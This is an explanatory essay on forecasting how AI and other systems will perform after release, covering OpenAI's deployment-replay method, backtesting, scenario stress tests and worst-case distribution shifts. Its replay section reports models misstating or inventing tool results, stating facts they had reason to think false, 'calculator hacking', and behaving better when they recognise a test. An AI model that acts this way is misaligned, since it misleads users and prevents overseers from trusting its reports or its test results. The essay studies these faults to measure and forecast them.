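A developer about to release a new language model has no scores for it from real use. Replay uses the previous model's conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search or producing hateful content. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI grades its real replies in the same way and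 compares the results with the forecasts.

The grocery service would also need a grader if it replayed last month's requests through a new version. It would have records of whether customers accepted the old suggestions, but no customer would have seen the new ones.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the method. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

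Unlike tests written by hand, replay is hard for a model to tell from real use. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional test material.

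The team compared replay with OpenAI's existing method, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of a fault had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where none of the models failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. An assessor also doesn't know before the release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

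Assuming that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model takes less work than replay, and replay did not give better forecasts overall. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test found no evidence of an advantage ($p = 0.66$). The predictions of 20 April at first seemed slightly more accurate than the unchanged rates, though the difference was not statistically significant. This apparent lead disappeared when the team corrected one of GPT-5.2's rates, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

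The individual forecasts show why the average came out this way. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
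| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted a threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly, a change that a forecast of unchanged rates would have missed. But it also predicted large falls in two faults that became more common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the old rate would have been too low by a factor of about three. Replay was more accurate than the old rate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less, because its errors were larger than the changes it had to detect.

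Replay can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. An automated search of the replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

### Why changed inputs caused less error than the test environment

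Replay can go wrong because people start to ask for different things, or because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own real conversations through GPT-5.4. These inputs matched real use, so any remaining gap from the real rates came from the test environment. The replay of GPT-5.2's conversations used the same environment, so comparing the two replays isolated the effect of the inputs.

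Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from what real users were getting, which they have since corrected. A harder problem is that a reply may depend on a web page or file that has changed since the original conversation.

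The short gap between the two sets of conversations helps explain why changed inputs had little effect. The GPT-5.2 conversations took place between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, and the team measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour from 12 to 26 March, roughly six to fifteen weeks later. People probably asked ChatGPT for much the same things in both periods. A new mix of requests also changes the overall rate of unwanted behaviour only to the extent that some requests cause more of it than others. A fault in the environment, by contrast, can distort the model's behaviour in every conversation that uses a tool, and calculator hacking happens only when the model uses a tool. After a longer gap, or an event like the one Instacart faced in March 2020, changed inputs could well become the larger source of error.

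For coding tasks, in which a model may call its tools hundreds of times, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then compared a real session with an imitated one and tried to identify the real one. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

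Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 much older conversations through each of three newer models. These came from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, for which volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, errors of that size would give a forecast of about 24.4 or 4.1 from WildChat, and about 17.5 or 5.7 from the recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

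Besides being older, WildChat's conversations come from volunteers who may not resemble ChatGPT's current users, and much weaker models wrote the assistant's side. The comparison is more useful as a guide for outside assessors, who usually have no access to a developer's private records. They can get a rough forecast from public data, but the developer can get a better one. Even OpenAI's forecast left out business customers, conversations with attached files and other companies' products built on its models.

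### What the record leaves out

Moving the cut-off produces many tests, but they all draw on the same sequence of events. A grocery service with monthly cut-offs from 2018 to 2025 would get almost a hundred comparisons, but they would cover only one pandemic. If the assessor treats these comparisons as independent, her margin of error will be too narrow. She can also fool herself by testing many versions of the system on the same past, since one is likely to fit it well by luck.

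The evidence for both methods comes mostly from short-term forecasts. Thomas and colleagues forecast only the next month or the next year, and errors grew as the latest available score got older. On LiveCodeBench, the average error was about 8 points when that score was one month old and about 19 points when it was twelve months old. Longer forecasts are also harder to test because each test needs more data. If a service has six years of data and needs the first two for training, the remaining four allow only two separate tests of a two-year forecast.

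Sudden breaks are rare in any record, and a long run of good forecasts gives little warning of one. When Instacart's score dropped in March 2020, a forecast based on the latest score would have been off by 32 points, however small its earlier errors.

Zhou and colleagues found that coding changes in American cancer records caused abrupt shifts in how well models predicted survival. In 1988 the registries introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and predictions immediately improved. In 2003 they dropped those codes, and many models that relied on them suddenly got much worse. A backtest in 2002 that went back only to 1988 would have missed this danger. A longer one might have caught it for lung cancer, because an earlier set of codes had been introduced and dropped in the 1980s with a similar effect. For the same reason, models trained on the whole lung cancer record performed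 better in 2003 than models trained on only the last four years. Recent scores may be the best guide to an ordinary year, but old data can help when a break makes new data resemble it.

With language models, the training data may also include the "future" that the assessor is trying to hide. A model trained on web pages from 2025 has been exposed to reports of the 2020 toilet paper shortage, whatever date the assessor tells it to assume. Auditors often check for this by comparing a model's forecasts of events before and after the end of its training data, and they treat better results on the earlier events as a sign of memorised answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. The paper tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after training had ended, so no model could have memorised them. Four of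 the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Training data is legitimately more informative about the weeks just after training than about the following year, which produces the same pattern as memorisation.

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two explanations, however many questions the auditor uses. If even a faint memory of the outcome moves a forecast halfway from what the model would otherwise have estimated to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. An auditor who knows exactly when the training data end can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since error should rise gradually if the model isn't remembering outcomes. She can also use a second model, whose training ended before any of the test events, to measure how much of the decline in accuracy is normal. Or she can test only on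 events after the training data end, but for a new model that may leave her with a few weeks of history.

A new model can also change what people ask for. The replayed conversations come from people who knew roughly what the old model could do and mostly didn't ask for more. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay would work after a large jump in abilities. If the grocery service could plan a week of meals around whatever was in stock, customers would start mentioning allergies, budgets and guests. Last month's requests for a replacement pack of eggs contain almost no such details, so the assessor would have to write the new kind of request herself.

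## Stress tests built from scenarios, and what they assume

An assessor worried about an event that isn't in the service's records can describe it and create the requests it would bring. A scenario is a future condition described this way and turned into inputs. A stress test is a test under conditions deliberately made harder than normal. Unlike a backtest or a replay, a stress test built from scenarios can cover a future that resembles nothing on record, but its result depends on the assessor's assumptions about that future.

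### From a described event to a result

Suppose the assessor wants to know how the grocery service would cope with a sudden run on staple foods such as pasta, rice and tinned soup. She proceeds as follows:

1. She lists what could change, such as demand, stock, deliveries and shop rules.
2. She describes one scenario in words: over a weekend, many households stock up on staples, and shops can't refill the shelves for several days.
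3. She turns the description into parameters, each with a range from mild to severe.
4. She generates requests for each combination of parameters and works out the right answers.
5. She runs the service on these requests.
6. She compares its error rate with a limit that she set before the run.

A simple version needs only two parameters. The first, $w$, is the share of replacement requests that concern staples, normally 10%. The second, $q$, is the share of suggested staple replacements that are out of stock because of the run. To generate the inputs, the assessor takes last month's real requests, repeats those for staples until they make up a share $w$ of the total, and marks a share $q$ of the staple replacements as out of stock. A suggestion counts as right if the product is on the shelf and the customer would accept it.

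The service normally has to keep its errors below 5%, but the assessor might allow 10% in a crisis. She should set the crisis limit before she sees any results, or she may be tempted to choose one that the service meets. Business data can help her choose it. For example, Instacart found that customers whose orders had every item in stock were twice as likely to order again as customers with many missing items.

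Suppose the service can't see what is on the shelves and gets 4% of its suggestions wrong even when the products are in stock. Its error rate on staples is then $4\% + 96\%\times q$, and its total error rate is

$$R(w,q) = 4\% + 96\%\times wq .$$

| Staple replacements missing ($q$) | Errors when staples are 10% of requests | Errors at 30% | Errors at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
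| 10% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| 40% | 7.8% | 15.5% | 23.2% |

A real service may not follow this formula, so the assessor has to run the service itself. If the service favours popular products, for example, it may keep suggesting the ones that sell out first, and its errors would rise faster than in the table.

The result is most useful when reported for each level of severity. When staples are half of all requests, the service stays within the 10% limit until 12.5% of the replacements are missing. When they are 30% of requests, it stays within the limit until about 21% are missing. The average of the 12 results is 9.0%, so an assessor who reported only the average would pass the service and hide the conditions under which it fails. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports a similar problem with image classifiers, whose ranking changed across seven levels of picture contrast,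 which an overall average could not show.

### Why random noise cannot stand in for an event

A simpler way to make a test harder is to alter the data at random, for example by marking some products as missing without considering why they might be. Suppose staples make up 10% of the catalogue and a run removes 20% of them, which is 2% of all products. If the assessor instead removes 2% of all products at random, each suggestion has a 2% chance of being missing, and the error rate is 5.9%. In the run, where staples make up half of all requests, the error rate is 13.6%. Both tests remove the same number of products, but the run removes products that people request more often.

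Shortages also come in clusters. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2020), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, used British households' scanned purchases to study the days before the first COVID-19 lockdown. Demand rose mainly in 30 of 138 product categories, including soap, soup, canned goods and dried pasta. If a shop sells 20 kinds of pasta and each has an independent 2% chance of being missing, the chance that all 20 are missing is about 1 in $10^{34}$. Removing products at random would therefore almost never empty the pasta shelf, though a rush of buying can empty it in an afternoon.

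*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) makes this argument about systems that forecast quantities over time, such as electricity demand. Its main example is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. The cold drove demand for heating to a record and froze power plants, and linked sensor failures followed. Models that had made small errors on earlier test data now had to forecast under all these conditions at once. Independent noise can't reproduce these conditions, because it has no beginning, peak or decline and can't make one fault cause another.

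Zhao and colleagues propose that each test case should have five parts:

$$(\tilde X,\ \tilde Y,\ \Theta,\ \phi,\ \delta), \qquad \tilde X = \phi(X;\Theta), \qquad \delta = \kappa(\Theta).$$

Here $X$ is an ordinary past input and $\Theta$ is the list of scenario parameters, such as $w$ and $q$. The failure operator $\phi$ is the explicit procedure that turns $X$ into the stressed input $\tilde X$. The target $\tilde Y$ is the right answer under stress. It equals the old answer $Y$ if the event disturbs only the input, as when a sensor breaks but the weather it measures is unaffected. In the grocery run $\tilde Y$ differs from $Y$, because a replacement that was right last month is wrong if it is now out of stock. The difficulty $\delta$ is a single number that rises as the parameters become more severe. For the grocery service, $\delta = wq$ would work, since it is the share of all requests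 whose suggested replacement is missing because of the run.

The assessor then reports

$$R(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\tilde X),\tilde Y)\mid \Theta\big],$$

the average loss for given values of the parameters, instead of one average over everything.

Zhao and colleagues set four conditions for the parameters. An expert in the field must be able to recognise what each one means, they must be combinable, they must describe a mechanism and not only a statistical pattern, and difficulty must rise predictably as they change. The scenarios should include both temporary events and lasting changes, affecting one quantity or several at once. Assessors should also vary changes in the world separately from faults in observing it. For the grocery service, shelves might be empty, or the shop's stock records might be out of date. An assessor who always changed both together couldn't tell which one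 caused the errors.

This position paper defines a kind of test and argues for it, but Zhao and colleagues report no experiment in which models that did well on such tests also did well in a later crisis. They answer the objection that invented events are less real than historical ones by saying that a test is valid if it preserves the structure of real failures. That seems right, but someone still has to show that a given scenario preserves that structure, and there is nothing to compare the scenario with if the event has never happened.

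### What has to be true for the result to carry over

The assessor can only test causes that she has listed. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, researchers who inject errors or simulate shifts before deployment choose the possible failures when they design the test. In the grocery example, she might forget that shops ration goods during a run. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* describes a tool the company had to build in 2020 so that retailers could send it their quantity limits. A customer who wants six packs of pasta but may buy only two needs a different kind of replacement, even though pasta is in stock.

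Bank supervisors face the same difficulty. Fortune (2012) criticised the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, for testing banks against a repeat of the 2008 crisis, with the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falling to 1.64%, but not against a steep rise in rates, which could also have caused large losses. Leaving out a cause can also make a test too harsh. The Minneapolis Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, projected loan losses for 2020 from their past relationship with unemployment, and concluded that government support had protected banks from huge losses. A test that used the right unemployment figures but left out government support would have failed banks that survived.

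The listed causes also have to occur in realistic combinations. The table treats $w$ and $q$ as independent, but empty shelves themselves generate requests for replacements. IFS's *Pre-lockdown “panic buying” involved many more households than usual buying storable groceries*, a release from a British economic research institute, reports that daily spending on storable staples peaked on 14 March 2020 at over 80% above its average for January and February. Suppose customers normally order 1,000 items, 100 of them staples, and 5% of all products are missing on an ordinary day. During panic buying, orders for staples rise to 180, and a further 20% of staples go missing. The service then receives 45 replacement requests for staples and 45 for everything else, so $w$ is 50% and the error rate is 13.6%. An assessor who raised $q$ to 20% but left $w$ at 10% would have calculated an error rate of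 5.9% and passed the service. When the two parameters move together, the service exceeds its limit once about 14% of the replacements are missing, whereas with $w$ held at 10% it seems to stay within the limit until more than 60% are missing.

Even a correctly described scenario can be converted into the wrong test data. To represent panic buying, the assessor might multiply the quantities in existing orders by ten. But the IFS analysis of millions of transactions found that the surge came mainly from many more households buying these products, in moderate amounts. A service that relies on each customer's past purchases would have little data on what these new buyers of tinned soup like. The inflated orders would instead test how it handles bulk buying by regular customers.

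A stress test's range of severity has to include the conditions that later occur. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* reports that Instacart's found rate, or how often an item is on the shelf where it should be, was usually above 90% before the pandemic and fell to 60% in late March 2020. These figures are so close to Vanian's that both may describe the same measure, in which case the drop partly reflects empty shelves and not only the model's errors. The 60% figure suggests that about 40% of ordered items were missing on average, and probably more of the staples. With 40% of staples missing and the same 80% rise in orders, staples would make up over 60% of replacement requests, which is beyond the right-hand edge of the table. An assessor who had chosen her range in 2019 from a few bad weekends would probably have stopped well short of this. Money and Banking's *Stress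 tests lack COVID-scale stress* makes a similar complaint about American bank tests in 2020.

Stress tests built from scenarios also assume that what counts as a right answer stays the same during the event. A customer may reject rice as a replacement for pasta in a normal week but be glad of it during a shortage. Scoring the service against old acceptance records would then make it look worse than it is. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, note that stress tests "can also expire, as social norms change over time". The assessor can ask people to judge the suggestions as if the shelves were empty, or use simulated customers, but those answers are assumptions too.

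Finally, the developer must not have tuned the system to the scenarios. A developer who knows that the test removes pasta could add a rule that offers rice whenever pasta is missing, and the service would pass without coping any better with a shortage of flour. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest hiding some tests from the people who train the system and giving them only a score or a pass or fail. Zhao and colleagues would publish the parameters but hold back certain combinations of them. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't cover causes missing from the published list.

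Keeping a scenario secret prevents outsiders from checking it. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also want stress tests to contain only real examples, since a dishonest tester could craft artificial ones to get whatever result she wanted. An assessor of future inputs can't meet that condition, but she can start from real requests, after the test publish the procedure used to change them, and let others judge whether the changed requests are believable.

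### How the official test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed

Several of these assumptions failed together in the official stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy or guarantee home loans. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions. The test took almost a decade to develop and came into force in 2002. Prominent economists concluded that a company able to pass it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported capital well above the requirement in all 24 quarters in which the test applied. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public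 money.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The test used a scenario for house prices and interest rates, and a separate statistical model that predicted borrower defaults from that scenario. The researchers could therefore check the model on its own by giving it the actual prices and rates. It still greatly underestimated defaults. In 2008, about 2.5% of the loans defaulted within two years, against a forecast of around 0.5%.

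OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, someone who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16. Refitting the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. The model also left out relevant causes of default, such as local unemployment, and measured house prices only for large regions. Adding unemployment and county-level prices improved the forecasts further.

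The scenario was also too mild. It copied house prices in one group of southern states between 1984 and 1993, where they fell 11% from peak to trough, whereas national prices fell almost 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues don't think this alone shows that the test was flawed, because a scenario extreme enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saved. They are more critical of its timing, because prices in the scenario rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default.

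These changes would also have given an earlier warning. The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. The original model's estimate of losses under stress didn't exceed that level until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies collapsed. With regular updates, it would have exceeded it in the fourth quarter of 2007. With the extra causes and the true path of house prices as well, the estimate would have been 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

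The companies would have passed even this improved test in 2005, because it assumed that they would take on no new business. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, after the earlier tests were run. An official review in 2002 had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. An AI system that keeps learning raises a similar problem, because it may have changed between the test and the crisis.

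The law required OFHEO to publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the test, and OFHEO published every equation and parameter. This slowed changes to the test, and Frame and colleagues argue that it also turned the test into a compliance exercise and let the companies take risks that the model captured poorly. They show no direct evidence that the companies chose loans to suit the model. The companies' political influence also gave OFHEO reasons to avoid changes they opposed, so better statistics alone might not have fixed the test.

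### Evidence that scenario tests can predict

Other bank tests have done better. They are hard to check directly because the bad scenario almost never happens as described. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) checked the 2014 European tests indirectly. Each of the 123 banks tested had reported its expected losses in a normal scenario and a bad one. The researchers used both sets of figures to estimate how strongly each bank's losses depended on growth, inflation and unemployment. They then used the real values of those three quantities to predict losses, and compared the predictions with the actual losses. The predictions were informative and, on average, neither too high nor too low.

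Some evidence suggested that the figures understated the risks in countries whose banking systems were already weak, where an accurate test matters most. The check also covers only conditions that occurred, and these were usually far from the bad scenario. It supports how the test translates economic conditions into losses in fairly ordinary years, but that relationship might not hold in a severe recession. *On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models* used the financial crisis as the scenario. The models differed greatly in how well they forecast banks' performance, and a simple one-equation model did best by far. How well the models fit the data used to build them gave no sign of these differences.

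For AI systems, some of the most direct evidence comes from medical images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from only one make of scanner, or from patients of only one recorded sex. They also trained a generative model and used it to redraw test images as though they came from the other scanner or a patient of the other sex, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They then ran the classifiers on the redrawn images and on real images from the other group, which they had matched for age and for how common pneumonia was. A second experiment used mammograms, with classifiers that sorted breast density into four grades.

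The team compared the change in performance on redrawn images with the change on real ones. They did the same for simple edits, such as more contrast or blur:

| Shift | Redrawn images: direction of change correct | Redrawn images: correlation with real change | Best simple edit: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Chest X-ray, sex | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
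| Chest X-ray, both | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammogram, scanner | 96% | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 |

In some cases, the estimated changes in performance matched the real ones poorly. When classifiers trained on men's X-rays were tested on women's, none of the methods tracked the real changes consistently, perhaps because those changes were small and variable. For mammograms, tests on the redrawn images underestimated the real drop in performance, particularly for the 2000D scanner. Their average error for that scanner was 0.031 on the team's performance scale, which runs up to 1, compared with 0.033 for the best simple edit. For another of the three mammography scanners, all the simple edits gave slightly more accurate estimates than the redrawn images.

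The correlation of 0.93 also depends partly on an easy contrast. Classifiers generally did worse on images from Philips scanners than on images from the other make. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. It would be about 0.53 if the simulation got this contrast right for all 18 classifiers, nine tested on each make, and otherwise ranked them at random. The team reports 0.49. The simulation may therefore predict which scanner make is riskier without reliably predicting which classifier will perform best on it. For patient sex, $\tau$ was 0.70, which requires some success at ranking classifiers within each group.

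A more basic limit is that the generative model was trained on images from the target groups, including those from the "new" scanner. Training required no diagnoses for these images, so the method can help when inputs exist but right answers don't. An assessor preparing for a scanner that nobody has built has no such images. Stammel and colleagues therefore recommend the method for specific shifts represented in the data and do not offer it as a way to predict arbitrary future conditions.

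Simple edits can work better than they did in this comparison, where the team applied each at one fixed strength. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models on artificially degraded images and on ACDC, a set of real images taken in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. Models' average performance across all the artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on the real images. The paper concludes that developers don't need to collect pictures of such conditions. That seems too strong, because *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation for the average but only a weak one for the fog and brightness corruptions, which are meant to imitate specific real conditions. The average may measure a model's general robustness. An assessor could use it to choose between models, but couldn't infer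 from the artificial fog alone how a model would perform in real fog.

### What a failure and a pass each show

A scenario test can be useful even if it predicts nothing. The Banque de France, France's central bank, distinguishes tests on a fictitious scenario from the exercises several central banks ran in 2020 to predict the pandemic's effect on banks. It considers those exercises closer to forecasting. A fire drill is useful even when nobody expects a fire that day, because it may reveal a locked exit. The grocery scenario reveals that the service suggests products without checking whether they are in stock. If the developer gives the service access to stock counts, the service should also cope better with a lorry drivers' strike or a flood, which the assessor never tested.

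This defence applies mainly to failures. One believable case in which the service breaks its limit shows a weakness, whatever the probability of that case. The assessor still has to read some of the failed requests, because the cause may be an error in her scenario or an outdated standard of what customers accept. A failure also doesn't show how urgent the repair is. A service that breaks down when 14% of the replacements are missing needs attention sooner than one that lasts until 60%, but she can compare the risks only if she knows something about how often shortages of each size occur.

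A pass is valid only if all the assumptions hold, and it covers only the conditions tested. Passing several varied scenarios gives more confidence than passing one, but there are far too many possible scenarios to try them all. The assessor could improve on her hand-picked values by having a computer search for damaging shifts, but she would still have to limit what may change. She could report that the service in the table had an error rate of at most 10%, judged by what customers accepted before the run, when staples made up at most half of all replacement requests and at most 12% of their replacements were missing. The test does not measure how likely a real run is to stay within those bounds.

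## Searching for the smallest change that makes a system fail

A hand-built scenario covers only the events that somebody thought of. An assessor can instead start from the failure. She picks an average loss that nobody would accept, such as 10% wrong suggestions from the grocery service, and computes the smallest shift in the distribution that would produce it. If that shift is small, the service is fragile, even if she doesn't know what might cause it.

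Bank supervisors already work backwards from a failure to what could cause it. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked banks to design geopolitical scenarios that would lower their main capital ratio by three percentage points. Most banks managed to translate their scenarios into specific risks, the ECB reported, but each still had to imagine an event. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2019), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, ask instead what it takes to break a risk model. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a method from the same year that changes the model's probabilities by the smallest amount needed to breach a chosen limit.

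### How to measure the smallest damaging shift

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply this kind of calculation to prediction models and automated decisions. Let $P_0$ be the distribution tested on, $Q$ any other distribution, $\ell$ the loss on a single case and $c$ the unacceptable average loss. The system's stability is

$$I_c=\min_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)\;:\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge c\big\}.$$

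The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Each kind of case has a ratio of new frequency to old, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over cases as they occur under the new distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as some cases become many times more common.

Searching through every possible distribution sounds hopeless, but the problem reduces to choosing a single number, $\lambda$:

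$$I_c=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\big\{\lambda c-\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{\lambda \ell}]\big\}.$$

The assessor replaces the expectation with an average over her test cases, so she needs only their losses. If $\lambda^*$ is the best value of $\lambda$, the smallest damaging shift multiplies the frequency of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda^*\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the case's loss. The cases with the highest losses get the largest factors because they raise the average most. Cases with the same loss get the same factor, since using different factors would make the shift larger without raising the average loss.

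Suppose the loss is the refund that the grocery service pays on an order. Refunds follow an exponential distribution with mean \$1, so most are small and a few are large, and the company could not afford an average of \$2. For this distribution $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\ell}]=1/(1-\lambda)$, so the assessor maximises $2\lambda+\log(1-\lambda)$. The maximum is at $\lambda^*=\tfrac12$, which gives a stability of $1-\ln 2$, or about 0.31. Under the worst shift, refunds near \$0 become about half as common, while the share of orders with refunds above \$6 rises from 0.25% to 5%.

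Now suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong suggestion and 0 for a right one, and the error rate must not rise from 5% to 10%. The smallest shift that takes it there doubles the frequency of wrong suggestions and makes right ones slightly rarer. Its size is

$$0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 0.021 .$$

Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can say how much loss they would tolerate but have little sense of how large a distribution shift is. They compare their approach to the debate about smoking and lung cancer. Sceptics suggested that some unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, might explain the link. Researchers calculated how strong that factor's influence would have to be to explain it, and found the required strength implausible.

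### Separating two equally accurate services

The figure of 0.021 applies to every service with a 5% error rate, because the calculation uses only that rate. It is also needlessly pessimistic, because the worst shift selects exactly the requests that the service gets wrong, wherever they occur, and no event in a shop would do that.

The remedy is to sort requests into groups that could become more common, and to replace the loss on each request with the average loss in its group. The mix of groups can then change, but the error rate within each group stays the same. Take two services that are each wrong on 5% of requests overall:

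| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on food (90% of requests) | 2% | 4% |
| Errors on cleaning and paper goods (10%) | 32% | 14% |
| Share of cleaning and paper goods at which total errors reach 10% | 27% | 60% |
| Stability, using group averages | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Service B can withstand a much larger change in the mix of requests. A third service that got 5% of requests wrong in each group would never reach 10% however the mix changed, so its stability would be infinite.

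The assessor has to choose the right groups. If she sorted requests by day of the week, and each service was equally accurate every day, both would look unbreakable. She also has to assume that a changed standard won't raise the error rates within the groups.

### How stability compared with later performance

Namkoong and colleagues checked the grouped version against real later data. They took the position of an analyst in 2015 predicting whether a low-income American has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They trained three types of model on 396 features from a national health survey, then computed each model's stability against changes in a short list of core characteristics, including education, working hours, enrolment in public health insurance and the number of home visits by health workers. They set the unacceptable error rate at 44%, about three times the error of the most accurate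 model.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability | Performance in later years, up to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.64 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 | Stayed steady |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 | Stayed steady |

The boosted trees would have looked best on an ordinary test, but their low stability correctly identified them as the least safe choice. They remained the least stable for limits from 28% to 50%. The team traced the decline to the number of home visits, which the model relied on heavily and which changed a lot over the period.

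The size of the stability figures was less informative. The random forest was only slightly more stable than the boosted trees but performed much better on the later data, while logistic regression was far more stable than the random forest and performed about equally well. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that their measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The test also covered only one survey and three models, and the later data already existed when they chose the characteristics, whereas an analyst working in 2015 might have left out home visits.

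Their other experiment used a simulated queue, where three types of job cost more the longer they wait. A neural network trained on the simulation had the lowest average cost, at 1,869. A simple rule, which serves the job whose cost is rising fastest relative to the time it needs, averaged 1,904. With the limit at about twice the network's cost, the rule was slightly more stable, at 0.236 against the network's 0.225. The rule also held up better than the network when the team simulated five changes, including a sudden rush of jobs and a gradual slowdown in service. The researchers chose these changes themselves, so this result is weaker evidence than the health survey.

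### Limiting the search to plausible shifts

An assessor can also fix how large a shift may be and look for the worst loss within that limit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this swaps the goal and the constraint. In one version they describe, the new distribution must be a subset of the old one, of at least a given size. The worst quarter of Service A's requests would contain all the cleaning and paper goods and some food, and would have an error rate of 14%. The worst 37.5% would have an error rate of exactly 10%, with cleaning and paper goods making up 27% of those requests. This is the same breaking point as before, but it is easier to explain to a shop manager than a stability of 0.11.

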